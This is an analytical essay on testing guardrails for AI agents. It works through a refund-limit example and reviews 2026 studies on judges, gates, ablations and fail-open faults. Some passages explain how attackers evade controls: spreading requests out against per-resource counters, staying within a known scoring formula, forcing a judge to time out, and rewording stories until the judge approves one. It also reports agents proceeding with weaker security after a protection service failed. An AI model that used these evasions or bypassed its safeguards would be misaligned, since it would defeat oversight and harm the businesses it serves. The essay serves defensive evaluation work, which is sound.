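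The researchers measured this effect on 100 simulated traces with a bad period of 20 intervals. When readiness fell abruptly, TRAP left the agent with too much authority for an average of 0.8 intervals. When the same decline took 5, 10 or 20 intervals, the averages were 18.9, 18.2 and 15.9. A symmetric rule, which required three readings in a row before moving the level in either direction, averaged about 10 intervals in every case. The signals were synthetic, no agent took part, and the levels controlled no actual permissions, so the test shows how the rule behaves but not how much harm it would prevent. Shihab and colleagues suggest triggering on low readiness as well as on sudden drops, but haven't tested this.

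AgentCap compares trust with fixed thresholds, so it would detect a slow decline that TRAP misses. But an attacker can exploit AgentCap's recovery rule by spacing out the anomalies.

An early version of Fernandez's Agent Control Protocol shared some of its event counts between unrelated kinds of work. Many harmless operations in one context could therefore raise an agent's risk score in another, and the protocol refused legitimate high-value requests. In the shop, thousands of parcel look-ups after a courier's accident could make the gate refuse an ordinary refund. Fernandez fixed the protocol by keeping a separate count for each combination of agent, type of action and resource.

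Separate counts make it easier to get around a limit by spreading activity out. In a test with several agents making the same request, each agent got two approvals before the protocol began to escalate, so ten agents would get 20. Similarly, if each order is a separate resource, an agent might get a new count with each order unless another rule covers the total. Fernandez also found that an attacker who knows the scoring formula can keep every request within the policy, so the protocol never intervenes. The shop's daily cap doesn't have this weakness, because knowing the cap doesn't help anyone exceed it.

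### Can a filter enforce a limit?

Fatmi (2026) argues in *Faramesh* that guardrails such as LlamaFirewall can't enforce anything, because they filter what a model reads or writes, and nothing can refuse the action itself once something has passed the filter. Fatmi's alternative, developed at Faramesh Labs, is a gate between the agent and its tools. It converts each proposed action to a standard form, so that differently worded requests for the same action get the same decision. It then permits the action, denies it or defers it for approval. The tools accept only calls that carry a signed approval for exactly that action.

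In Fatmi's own tests, none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded, nor did any of 10,000 attempts to reuse an old approval for a different action. But the paper also reports 99.93% "coverage" in normal operation, which is hard to reconcile with those results because its formula counts every execution without a valid approval as uncovered. Taken literally, the figure means that about seven in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid approval. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests, so the measure may have included attempts that the gate rejected.

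A developer can connect a filter to an agent's tools so that it can block an action before it takes effect. The shop's judge and PolicyGuard-4B, in its test on a web agent, can both do this. The argument against filters is right about those that have no connection to the tools.

What such a gate enforces is the rule "no refund without the judge's approval". The shop wants "no refund above $100", and the two rules agree only as far as the judge's recall reaches. If the judge misses 10% of forbidden refunds, one in ten gets through, for any amount that the payment service will pay. Repeated attempts make this worse. With independent errors, the chance that at least one of ten forbidden requests succeeds is

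1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A judge often answers similar requests the same way, so the real chance could be lower. But a customer who learns of each refusal can keep changing the story. The limit check refuses the tenth $400 request for the same reason as the first.

Fatmi's gate doesn't solve this problem either. It always gives the same decision in the same circumstances, but that decision can be wrong if the policy contains a bad rule. Fatmi leaves the content of the policy and the correctness of the agent's intentions outside the design.

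### Failing open and failing closed

Any of these components can also fail to produce a decision because it crashes, runs out of time or can't reach the data it needs. It fails open if the action then goes ahead, and fails closed if the system refuses or holds the action. Fatmi requires the gate to fail closed, and reports that the gate denied or deferred the action in all 200 tests with a timeout or an emergency shutdown.

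Fatmi also says that filters "fail open" when an attacker fools them, but this is a different problem. Failing closed only helps when a judge gives no answer, such as when it times out, so it has no effect when the judge wrongly answers "permitted".

If the shop's judge fails open, an attacker has a reason to make it fail, perhaps by sending a message so long that the judge runs out of time. The refund then goes to the payment service, where only the limit check can stop it. The limit check can also fail open by accident. If the database of past refunds is unavailable and the code treats the missing total as $0, the check will approve another $100 on an order that has already reached the cap. A check that fails closed would refuse the refund until it could read the total. The anomaly detector can't fail closed, because it runs only after the payment.

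Failing closed also holds up refunds for honest customers. If the judge is down for an hour, no refunds go out in that hour unless a colleague handles them. A language model's refusal to give a verdict also counts as a missing answer, and such refusals caused some of AlignmentCheck's false alarms on AgentDojo. The shop could use different settings for different actions, holding refunds when the judge is unavailable but still letting the agent tell customers where their parcels are.

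## How can one test which component enforces the limit?

Suppose the shop's agent has worked for a year behind an instruction, a judge and a limit check, and no order has cost more than $100 in refunds. This record doesn't show which protection kept the refunds down. If the agent always followed its instruction, no request above $100 ever reached the limit check, and the check could be broken without anyone noticing. To find out, the shop can build a copy of its systems with a simulated payment service and test it as follows:

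1. State the limit as a claim about effects, and measure effects instead of verdicts.
2. Replace the language model with a script that proposes forbidden actions.
3. Run every combination of components.
4. Fix the judge's answer at "allow" while everything else keeps running.
5. Make each component unavailable in turn.
6. Record what every component decides about every proposal, even if another component has already blocked it.

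### Measuring refunds instead of verdicts

The shop claims that refunds on one order never total more than $100. One can check this by adding up the money that the simulated payment service pays out, plus any store credit if the limit covers it. A judge's verdict is weaker evidence, because a guardrail can log a block even though the payment goes through. This would happen if the judge returned "forbidden" after its time limit, when the software had already sent the call. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise counts a violation only when an executed action breaks the policy.

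The test also has to cover indirect routes to the forbidden effect. According to *ActPlane* (2026), existing benchmarks test guardrails at the tool call, and none covers cases where an agent causes the effect another way, such as through a program it starts.

A count of successful attacks is still too coarse to identify the component responsible. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, sorts attacks on agents into four outcomes:

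- The model doesn't carry out the malicious request.
- The model starts on it and then stops by itself.
- The model carries it out, but the software around the model blocks the effect.
- The attack succeeds.

Only the last two outcomes test the guardrail. If 1,000 customers demand $400 and the agent declines every time, the attack success rate is zero, but the shop still doesn't know whether its limit check works.

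### Taking the model out of the test

An agent with no guardrail can still get a clean record if its model is good enough at following the policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that some tools in the customer-service benchmarks τ-bench and τ²-Bench carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. When an agent uses those tools, only the model's obedience prevents a violation.

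The shop should therefore send tool calls from a script, in the same format the agent uses. The prompt's instruction has no effect in these runs because no model reads it. The script should attach a conversation to each call, including some with persuasive stories, because the judge bases its verdict on the conversation.

The forbidden calls need to resemble permitted ones. In the test cases that Shang and colleagues built, every violation uses a permitted tool, so a guard can't pass by rejecting unfamiliar tools. It has to detect, for example, that the amount of a transfer is too high. *LEANGUARD* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of forbidden call that make a useful checklist: calls with missing or malformed fields, calls that don't fit the current state of the records, calls in the wrong order, calls without the necessary authority, and calls that the policy prohibits outright.

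For the shop, the script might request $101, then $400, then $60 twice on one order, then $60 twice at the same time. It should also request exactly $100 and some smaller amounts, because otherwise a gate that refused everything would pass the test.

### Running every combination

Three components that can each be on or off give 2³ = 8 combinations. The anomaly detector is not one of the three because it runs after the payment.

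Suppose the instruction prevents 90% of over-limit attempts, the judge stops 80% of the rest, and the limit check stops every attempt that reaches it. Suppose also that the instruction and the judge fail independently. These figures are invented, and a real instruction may do much less. In *AIRGuard* (2026), putting the policy in the prompt lowered the attack success rate only from 22% to 17%. The table starts from 1,000 conversations in which an unprotected agent would pay more than $100.

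| Instruction | Judge | Limit check | Over-limit refunds paid | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 1,000 | 0 |
| On | Off | Off | 100 | 0.90 |
| Off | On | Off | 200 | 0.80 |
| Off | Off | On | 0 | 1.00 |
| On | On | Off | 20 | 0.98 |
| On | Off | On | 0 | 1.00 |
| Off | On | On | 0 | 1.00 |
| On | On | On | 0 | 1.00 |

The script can supply the results for every row in which the instruction is off. The other four rows require the real model because they measure how the instruction affects the model.

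Many evaluations test only the complete system and versions with one part removed. For the shop, that test would show no change without the instruction or the judge, and 20 refunds (2%) without the limit check. The limit check would look like a minor improvement on a system that already worked. If the shop had a second, identical check, removing either one would change nothing, so both would look useless. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same effect among cooperating agents, where removing one agent has no effect if another does the same work.

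The row with only the limit check on has no over-limit refunds, so that check is enough to enforce the limit in this test. The row with only that check off has 20, so the other two protections don't enforce the limit without it.

The figure of 20 assumes that the instruction and the judge fail independently. A story that persuades the agent may persuade the judge too, since both are language models reading the same text. If the instruction fails in 10% of conversations and the judge in 20%, both could fail in anywhere from 0% to 10% of conversations, so without the limit check the shop might pay between 0 and 100 over-limit refunds. The shop can't calculate the true number from the separate rates, so it has to run the instruction and the judge together.

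If every combination of components is tested, the number of runs doubles with each added component. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers all 32 combinations of five components of an agent's software, but ten components would need 1,024 runs.

The conditions also have to be comparable. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a test of 17 conditions, each pairing one guardrail set-up with one model. The researchers fixed the tasks, policies, prompts, scoring code and rules for excluding trials before running any trials. They also checked that a matching policy changed what passed between the agent and its tools, because a component would look worthless if the switch for it had no effect.

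### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value is a standard way to turn such a table into one number per component. *Compositional RL* (2026) explains it for groups of language models. Start with nothing, add the members one at a time, and note how much each adds when it joins. A member's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

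Here *v* is the share of over-limit refunds prevented, *n* is the number of components, and the sum runs over every set S of components that doesn't contain *i*. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. The shop's three components have six orders:

| Order of adding | Instruction adds | Judge adds | Limit check adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, judge, limit check | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
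| Instruction, limit check, judge | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Judge, instruction, limit check | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Judge, limit check, instruction | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Limit check, instruction, judge | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Limit check, judge, instruction | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.33** | **0.28** | **0.39** |

Only the Shapley value divides a total in a way that meets these four conditions. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never changes any result gets nothing, and when two games are combined, each component's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

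These conditions make the division fair, but they don't account for worst cases. The shares of 0.33, 0.28 and 0.39 make the three protections look similar in value, although only the limit check caps what an order can cost. A better judge would make the shares more misleading. If it stopped 99% of attempts instead of 80%, the shares would be 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35. The judge and the limit check would then look equally valuable, but the judge would still let through one forbidden refund in 100, for any amount.

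Shapley values also depend on which attempts are in the test. Suppose a customer finds a story that gets past both the agent and the judge every time, and others copy it. The instruction's and the judge's shares then fall to zero and the limit check's share rises to 1, even though the limit check works as it did before.

A positive Shapley value doesn't show that the system needs a component. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this with two identical models, each of which can do the whole job. Both get a Shapley value of 1/2, although removing either one would change nothing. The shop should therefore publish the results for every combination of components and treat the Shapley values as a summary of average performance.

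### What a log of blocks leaves out

A running system usually logs only the first component to block a call. In the shop's 1,000 conversations, the instruction would leave 100 over-limit requests. The judge would block 80 of them and the limit check the other 20, so the log would make the judge look responsible for 80% of the protection. The instruction would not appear in the log, because a request that the agent never makes leaves no entry.

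If the shop put the limit check before the judge, the log would show 100 blocks by the limit check and none by the judge. The components would not have changed, so the log mainly reflects their order. To test them, the shop should send every proposal to both components and record both answers. It would then see that the limit check refuses all 100 requests and the judge refuses 80.

A late component may also receive an unrepresentative selection of calls. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) reports this for a guardrail called AttriGuard. Overall, AttriGuard blocked 36% of unauthorised calls and 47% of authorised ones. Among only the calls that reached its final check, it blocked 85% of the unauthorised ones and 66% of the authorised ones. The results differ because only 101 of the 240 unauthorised calls reached that check, compared with 169 of the 240 authorised ones.

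Detailed outcome records don't replace tests of the missing combinations either. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) tested a system in which a language model investigates network attacks, and software carries out its decision only if the model submits a valid report. They gave every failure a named cause, such as a malformed report or a decision not to act, so they knew where each run stopped. But they never ran the same models without the report requirement, and acknowledge that they therefore can't isolate its effect.

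### Fixing the judge's answer

When a test removes a judge, the system still has to do something with the calls that the judge would have received. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) show how much this choice can matter in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, a study of BARBICAN, their own group's gateway for tool calls. BARBICAN's early stages settle clear cases and send borderline ones to a classifier. Switching the classifier off changed 674, 135 or 12 of 25,000 decisions, depending on whether the gateway let the borderline cases through, left them unresolved or used its built-in fallback.

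Fixing the answer avoids this ambiguity. The system still sends the same calls to the judge and applies the same rules to its reply, but the reply is always "allow". A second run with the reply fixed at "forbid" gives an upper limit on the judge's influence, by the following argument:

1. If "allow" and "forbid" lead to the same outcome for a call, the judge's answer makes no difference to that call.
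2. The calls on which the answer does matter are therefore exactly those on which the two runs differ.
3. No judge in that position, however accurate, can change more decisions than this.

The number was 152 for BARBICAN's classifier, and all 152 inputs were attacks, so even a perfect classifier could not have released any more harmless inputs.

The shop can run the same two tests with the limit check on. For requests above $100, neither run pays anything, so improving the judge could not make the limit safer. For requests within the limit, the runs always differ, because the limit check approves the requests and the outcome depends on the judge. The judge therefore does not help enforce the $100 limit, but it may prevent many undeserved $90 refunds. A shop that removed the judge after seeing a zero in the limit test would lose that protection.

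The argument assumes that one decision doesn't affect later ones. The shop's running total breaks this assumption, because a $60 refund that the judge allows can cause the limit check to refuse the next refund. The script should reset the order's records before each trial, or treat a series of requests as one trial.

### Making a component unavailable

A judge that always answers "allow" is still running, so this test doesn't show what happens when the judge crashes. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a practical way to simulate failures, in which researchers placed small programs between an agent and the things it calls, including its guardrail checks. These programs can delay a reply, raise an error, send back corrupted data or reverse a guardrail's verdict without changing the agent's own code.

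The shop should inject such faults into the judge, the limit check and the database of past refunds, and then count the refunds paid. It needs to test the whole system, because one component's error handling can disable another's. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) reports an example from Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. An optional component uses a language model to check whether a tool call complies with a security policy, and five of the six ways its code can finish allow the call. Two later guards would block the call if a checker crashed, but they never do so here because the component has already turned its failure into an ordinary approval.

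The shop should also repeat these tests with the real model, which may look for another route when a service fails. In *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), researchers made the first three calls to a protection service fail. The experiments on such failures produced 314 cases in which an agent carried on with weaker security, and the agent still completed the task in 284 of them. An operator who monitored only task completion would have missed most of these cases.

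### What zero failures prove

Suppose the script makes *n* independent attempts and none gets through. If each attempt really succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 attempts without a success, the shop could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts would succeed. After 3,000, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% would. *BACGUARD* (2026) reports no false alarms in 1,732 realistic requests and gives an upper bound of 0.22% on the false-alarm rate, slightly higher than the 0.17% from this formula.

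The attempts also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve with code because a limit check gives the same answer to the same request every time. Sending 3,000 requests for $400, each on a fresh order, therefore counts as one test. The strength of the evidence depends on how many distinct ways of breaking the limit the script tries.

The bound also applies only to attempts like those in the test. Three thousand failed requests through the refund tool don't show whether the store-credit tool enforces the limit. Attackers also choose their requests deliberately and need to find only one that works. If one amount in a million got past the check, the failure rate for random amounts would be tiny, but anyone who knew the amount could use it every time.

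Somebody therefore has to inspect the code or prove that it works. A proof for the shop's limit check can be short:

1. Before the first refund, the total for the order is $0, which is within the limit.
2. The check approves a refund only if the amount is positive and the new total is at most $100.
3. The payment service pays the approved amount and records the new total in one indivisible step.
4. If the total was within the limit before a refund, it is therefore within the limit afterwards, however many refunds there are.

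The proof covers every series of requests, including those nobody thought to test. Writing the proof can also reveal mistakes. Suppose the programmer forgot to require a positive amount. A request to refund minus $300 would pass, because minus 300 is less than 100. If the check recorded this amount before the payment service rejected it, the total would be minus $300, and a request for $400 would then pass because it would bring the total to exactly $100. A test script that sent only positive amounts would never trigger this error.

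Verifying larger gates requires software. *LEANGUARD* verifies guardrails for agents using Lean, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof. But every proof rests on assumptions about the world outside the code. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* guarantees compliance only if, among other things, the facts supplied to its policy engine correctly describe what happened. The shop's proof likewise assumes that every refund goes through the payment service. The shop needs tests as well as a proof, because tests are still the best way to check those assumptions.

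### A benchmark with switchable protections

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides a test environment that supports several of these steps. It simulates the control room of a nuclear power station, where five language-model agents run the plant while an attacker sends them misleading messages. An attack succeeds only if the plant loses one of six safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core. The simulator tracks these functions directly, so no language model has to judge whether harm occurred.

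The environment has ten optional guardrail layers:

| Layer | Function |
|---|---|
| G1 | Checks whether the sender's role permits this class of action |
| G2 | Requires two people for high-impact actions |
| G3 | Gives the safety adviser a separate channel for vetoes |
| G4 | Checks the signatures of incoming messages |
| G5 | Requires a citation of the relevant procedure |
| G6 | Requires disclosure when someone demands urgent escalation |
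| G7 | Locks forbidden alarms and safety systems against bypassing |
| G8 | Limits how many messages each sender can send |
| G9 | Prevents changes to procedure documents |
| G10 | Turns on the full set |

The safety adviser is itself a language-model agent, and its authority has four levels. It can be absent, report without a veto, issue a veto that the senior operator may override with a documented reason, or issue a final veto. With these levels, a test can separate the quality of the advice from the adviser's power to enforce it.

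Since G10 turns on the other nine layers, there are at most 2⁹ × 4 = 2,048 combinations of layers and adviser levels. Some are invalid because certain layers depend on others. The paper's list of dependencies also numbers some layers differently from its main list, so anyone building a particular subset has to resolve that inconsistency.

The published experiments use only a small part of this design. They compare a system with all the optional layers to one with none, and a system with no adviser to one whose adviser can report but can't veto. These comparisons can show the layers' combined effect, but not which layer produces it.

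Two further components are always on, even in the baseline, G0. A classifier, written as ordinary code, assigns each action a level of authority based on the type of action, the system it affects and the state of the plant, and it forbids some actions outright. A simulated approval console then decides whether high-impact actions may proceed. The environment has no setting without these components, so nobody can assess either one by removing it. Lee and colleagues assume that the classifier works correctly, and their benchmark does not verify it.

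This also affects what one can conclude about the optional layers. Lee and colleagues say the lock in G7 is why attacks that try to hide alarms had poor results. But they never switched G7 on or off on its own, and the classifier already denies attempts to suppress forbidden alarms.

A script could test the classifier by sending forbidden actions straight to it. Inspecting the classifier would be more thorough, because its decisions come from a 60-entry table covering ten types of action and six combinations of system and plant state. A person could compare every entry with the intended rules in an afternoon, though someone would still have to confirm that the code follows the table and that every action passes through the classifier.

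### When the same people write the gate and the answers

A test is circular if its expected answers come from the same source as the component under test. If developers overlooked a case when they wrote a gate, their test will probably miss it too. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, measured how much difference this can make for a gate that checks files a coding agent wants to write. The gate blocks writes that fall outside permitted folders or contain passwords or other secrets, and it sends a person any changes that would disable software tests.

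Zabolotnii first wrote 87 forbidden cases, and the gate let seven through. After repairs it let none through, but that result was close to guaranteed because the repairs were based on those same cases.

For a more independent test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote new cases. It received the written policy and a public description of the gate, but not the gate's code, the earlier cases or any results. The gate let through 35 of its 79 forbidden cases. Zabolotnii then examined each of the 35:

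- Two resulted from a fault in the test set-up, and the gate refused them once this was fixed.
- Eleven contained placeholder passwords that the gate ignores by design.
- Six weakened a software test in a way that a different check, absent from this experiment, should catch.
- Sixteen were real failures of the gate, including passwords split across several lines.

Without the second and third groups, the gate failed in 16 of 62 cases (26%, 95% interval 17% to 38%). The gate's author judged which cases to exclude, and a sceptical reader could prefer the original 35 of 79 (44%). Both rates are far above the zero failures in the author's own cases.

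Separate authors can still miss the same problem if they work from the same policy. In another of Zabolotnii's experiments, two separately written programs and two sessions of a language model all gave the same answers on 72 attempted actions. All four followed the same specification, so their agreement shows that the specification is clear but not that it is right.

The shop could ask someone who hasn't seen the limit check to write the forbidden requests, and store them before the first run. It would need new requests after each repair, because the old ones can show only that the known faults are gone. If the policy limit is "$100 per order" and nobody has thought about store credit, the limit check could still pass every test while a customer receives $200. The shop would find this gap by adding up everything customers received on each order, using the accounts instead of the guardrail's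 records.

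## What have tests of individual components found?

In the five 2026 studies below, researchers switched off parts of a guardrail system, or compared an agent with and without a gate, and measured what changed. Each team tested its own guardrail, and none tried every combination of components. Some of their conclusions are stronger than their results support.

### Removing one part at a time

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a guardrail for robots. In their simulation, an agent controls a robot arm on a mobile base by asking to use skills such as grasping an object or driving somewhere. The guardrail has five main components:

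- Capability admission checks whether the agent may use the skill at all in the current setting.
- The policy guard checks the details of the request, such as force, speed and location.
- Human override holds back risky requests until a person approves them.
- The execution watcher monitors the robot while it works and can interrupt it.
- The recovery manager decides what happens after a failure, such as another attempt or a return to a safe position.

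The researchers tested the full system and five versions that each lacked one component. Half of the trials contained a forbidden request, such as one to enter a closed zone. In the other half, the researchers made something go wrong during execution, for example by having a person walk into the workspace.

| Version | Forbidden requests stopped | Violations detected during execution | Successful recoveries |
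|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.972 | 0.585 | 0.930 |
| No capability admission | 0.509 | 0.584 | 0.912 |
| No policy guard | 0.567 | 0.611 | 0.922 |
| No human override | 0.793 | 0.605 | 0.916 |
| No execution watcher | 0.972 | 0 | 0.899 |
| No recovery manager | 0.972 | 0.578 | 0.311 |

Admission and the policy guard mostly stop different requests. Removing admission lowers the share of requests stopped by 0.463, and removing the policy guard lowers it by 0.405. The two overlap on only about 0.10 of requests, which either could stop without the other, so neither is an effective backup.

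Removing human override lowers the share by 0.179. The three drops add up to 1.047, more than the share the full system stopped. This is probably because some refusals need two components, though random variation between runs could explain some of the excess. For example, the policy guard might flag that a request requires approval, and human override might then hold it back. Removing either one would let the request through, so the test counts it in both drops. The sizes of all three drops also depend on which violations the researchers chose.

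Detection during execution falls to zero without the watcher because no other component checks for violations at that stage. The full system's rate of 0.585 comes from a simulated watcher, which detects a violation with a preset probability of 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the setting. From these presets, Qin and colleagues predicted a detection rate of 0.60 for their main experiment and measured 0.613. When they raised the preset from 0 to 1, detection rose from 0 to 0.964. The study therefore shows that a guardrail needs a way to react after it has approved an action, but it can't show how often a real watcher would detect a violation. The simulated one detected only 25% of cases where a person came too close, because it ignored people in every setting except the one designed for sharing space with them.

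The full system rejected none of the 493 permitted requests in the main experiment. But the simulation had a clear boundary between permitted and forbidden requests, and Qin and colleagues expect false rejections in real use.

### A score that can't register blocking

Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, describe AgentWarden, a guardrail for agents that run on OpenClaw. By default, an OpenClaw agent has at least 15 tools, including one that runs shell commands, even if its only task is to summarise a document. AgentWarden has three parts:

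- The capability governor works out the type of task, tells the agent about only the tools it needs, and adds the others to OpenClaw's deny list.
- A learned policy chooses those tools. Sidik and Rokach trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for successful tasks and penalised it for unused tools and blocked calls.
- The safety router inspects each tool call that the language model writes and removes dangerous ones before OpenClaw can run them. It always blocks shell commands and the creation of further agents. For most other calls, it uses fixed patterns and a small language model.

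Their main score is the Skill Economy Ratio:

ratio = (tools that the agent calls) / (tools available to it)

They measured it on 100 tasks with different parts switched off.

| Version | Tools available | Tools called | Ratio | Share of calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.5 | 1.01 | 0.227 | 4.8% |
| Fixed rules instead of the learned policy | 5.8 | 1.00 | 0.177 | 13.7% |
| No safety router | 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.225 | 12.1% |
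| No AgentWarden | 13.0 | 1.01 | 0.078 | 5.6% |

Sidik and Rokach conclude that the router adds nothing to the ratio but is "the sole mechanism preventing dangerous tool calls from reaching execution".

The router's lack of effect follows almost directly from the formula. The governor raises the ratio by removing tools, whereas the router acts after the agent has chosen a tool. Suppose the shop's agent has ten tools and calls two of them, one to look up an order and one to refund $400. The ratio is 0.2 whether the limit check blocks or allows the refund. It would therefore show no benefit from the limit check even if the check stopped every refund above $100.

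A useless restriction can also score well on the ratio. An agent with a single tool gets a perfect score if it calls that tool, whether or not it finishes the task. In tests outside the training simulation, both saved versions of the learned policy offered only a memory search for every type of task. AgentWarden now detects this failure and returns to its fixed rules.

The ablation doesn't report how many dangerous calls OpenClaw executed under each version, so it doesn't establish that only the router stops them. It does report the share of calls blocked, which was 12.1% without the router and 5.6% without any part of AgentWarden. Sidik and Rokach don't explain whether something else was blocking calls or the figure measures something different.

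They write that the system also has a deny list, which prevents an agent from calling a denied tool even if it tries to. In a separate test with 100 adversarial tasks, the router blocked calls in 38, the language model refused 54, and the remaining eight led to no dangerous call. The router stopped some dangerous calls, but without separate tests of the router and the deny list, we can't tell how many of them the deny list would have stopped anyway.

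The router is also much weaker against attacks that use ordinary tools. On AgentDojo, 90.3% of 949 attacks succeeded without AgentWarden and 88.9% with it. Sidik and Rokach say this is expected because the attacker's text arrives in a tool's results, while AgentWarden controls tool calls. But a hijacked agent usually has to make a tool call to send the attacker's email or payment, so the router had a chance to block most of these attacks. It probably let them through because it checks for dangerous tools and suspicious text, and a fraudulent payment uses the same tool as a legitimate one.

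In another framework, DeepAgents, some commands never reached the router because one setting runs shell commands on the user's computer without a tool call from the language model. A router that reads only the model's output can't enforce anything on those commands.

### Which airline gate produced the gain?

*Reason Less, Verify More* measures how gates affect completed work. The gates guard the airline tools in τ²-Bench, which don't enforce the airline's policy themselves. Before the agent changes a booking, ordinary code reads the database and refuses the change if it breaks one of four rules. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and can try something else.

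With GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, agents completed 74 of 250 runs without the gates (29.6%) and 105 of 250 with them (42.0%). The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new runs in each condition and got 30.8% and 43.1%, so the gain of about 12 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new runs used the same 50 tasks, and the researchers had written the gates for the same policy, so the gain could be smaller on new tasks.

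Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused something. Success rose by 19.2 points on those and by 5.0 points on the other 24:

(26/50) × 19.2 + (24/50) × 5.0 ≈ 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4

The gates did nothing on the 24 other tasks, so the 2.4 points are probably chance variation.

To find out which gate mattered, the researchers examined refusals from the four gates and a fifth candidate. They counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the change. They also removed each gate in turn from the set of five.

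| Gate | Refusals | Correct | Wrong | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only bookings that qualify | 161 | 161 | 0 | −2 points |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 | +3 points |
| Apply the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | +3 points |
| Restrict basic economy tickets (fifth candidate) | 18 | 15 | 3 | +6 points |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 | +4 points |

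The researchers attribute almost the whole gain to the cancellation gate. It made the most refusals, none of them wrong, and it was the only gate whose removal lowered success. But removing it lowered success by only 2 points, while the four gates together had raised it by 12.4. If the cancellation gate had produced nearly all of that gain, removing it should have lowered success far more.

One possible explanation is that the gate that requires the agent to read a record first stopped some of the same cancellations. Chance may also have played a part, since two sets of 250 runs can easily differ by a few points. The most direct test would be to run the cancellation gate alone, but the researchers report no such run.

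This gate had a clear effect on one task, in which a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled the request correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The gate bases its decision on the booking record, so the customer's false information doesn't affect it.

Part of the gain could come from the explanation that accompanies each refusal. An agent that learns why a booking doesn't qualify can look for a permitted alternative, and it might have done so without a gate if it had received the same reminder at the right moment. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of blocking the change. Comparing the full explanation with a bare "refused" would show how much of the recovery depends on the explanation, since the gate would stop the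 forbidden change in either case.

The gates also helped a newer model, GPT-5.2, whose success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, a gain of 10.4 points (95% interval 0.4 to 20.8). In 43 of its 250 runs, this model still attempted at least one change that the gates refused. The researchers haven't repeated this experiment.

### How many rules can code check?

The airline gates can work because code can check the proposed call against each of their rules using the database. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety to find out how common such rules are. Of these, 49 gave the agent no rules, and another 19 gave only vague goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without saying what counts as unsafe.

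They then examined three sets of explicit rules: those for τ²-Bench's airline, a voice assistant in a car (CAR-bench), and an assistant that handles medical records (MedAgentBench). They judged that code could enforce 42 of 51 airline rules, 17 of 18 car rules and 34 of 57 medical rules, or 74% overall. Simple measures, such as checking a tool's arguments or asking the user to confirm, were enough for 88 of these 93 rules. The other five, all medical, required code that tracks the order of events or the movement of information.

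The 74% is a rough guide to what companies would find in their own policies. MedAgentBench had no policy, so Hong and colleagues had language models write one. The researchers also decided for themselves which rules were enforceable, although they built and tested working checks for most of them.

The remaining rules concern things like tone, invented facts and common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code can't reliably recognise every way of asking. Hong and colleagues suggest that a company could use a cruder rule that unlocks compensation only after the customer types the exact word "compensation". Code can enforce that rule, but the rule would turn away a customer who writes "I want something for the delay".

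Hong and colleagues tested agents with and without the checks. All the agents had the full policy in their prompts.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

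With the checks in place, the violation rate was zero in every row, but this was guaranteed because the code that refused calls in this condition also counted violations in the other. If a check implemented its rule incorrectly, the error wouldn't show up in either column. CAR-bench's own policy score rose from 0.83 to 0.97. This is better evidence because the score doesn't use the same code, although it relies partly on a language model as a judge.

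The violation rates without checks are also approximate. Some checks needed information that the original tools didn't request, such as the customer's identity. Hong and colleagues went back to the point before the tool call and asked the model for the missing information. If the model couldn't supply it, they counted the run as a violation, even though the action might have been permitted. They couldn't classify another 10% of GPT-5's airline runs.

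Agents completed more tasks with the checks in all four comparisons. The improvement was statistically significant for the car and medical assistants but not for the airline, where each condition had only 50 runs. *Reason Less, Verify More* makes the airline result for GPT-4o more convincing, because it had many more runs and also found a gain of about 12 points with a weaker model. For newer models, the two studies found gains of 2 and 10 points, and both estimates are uncertain.

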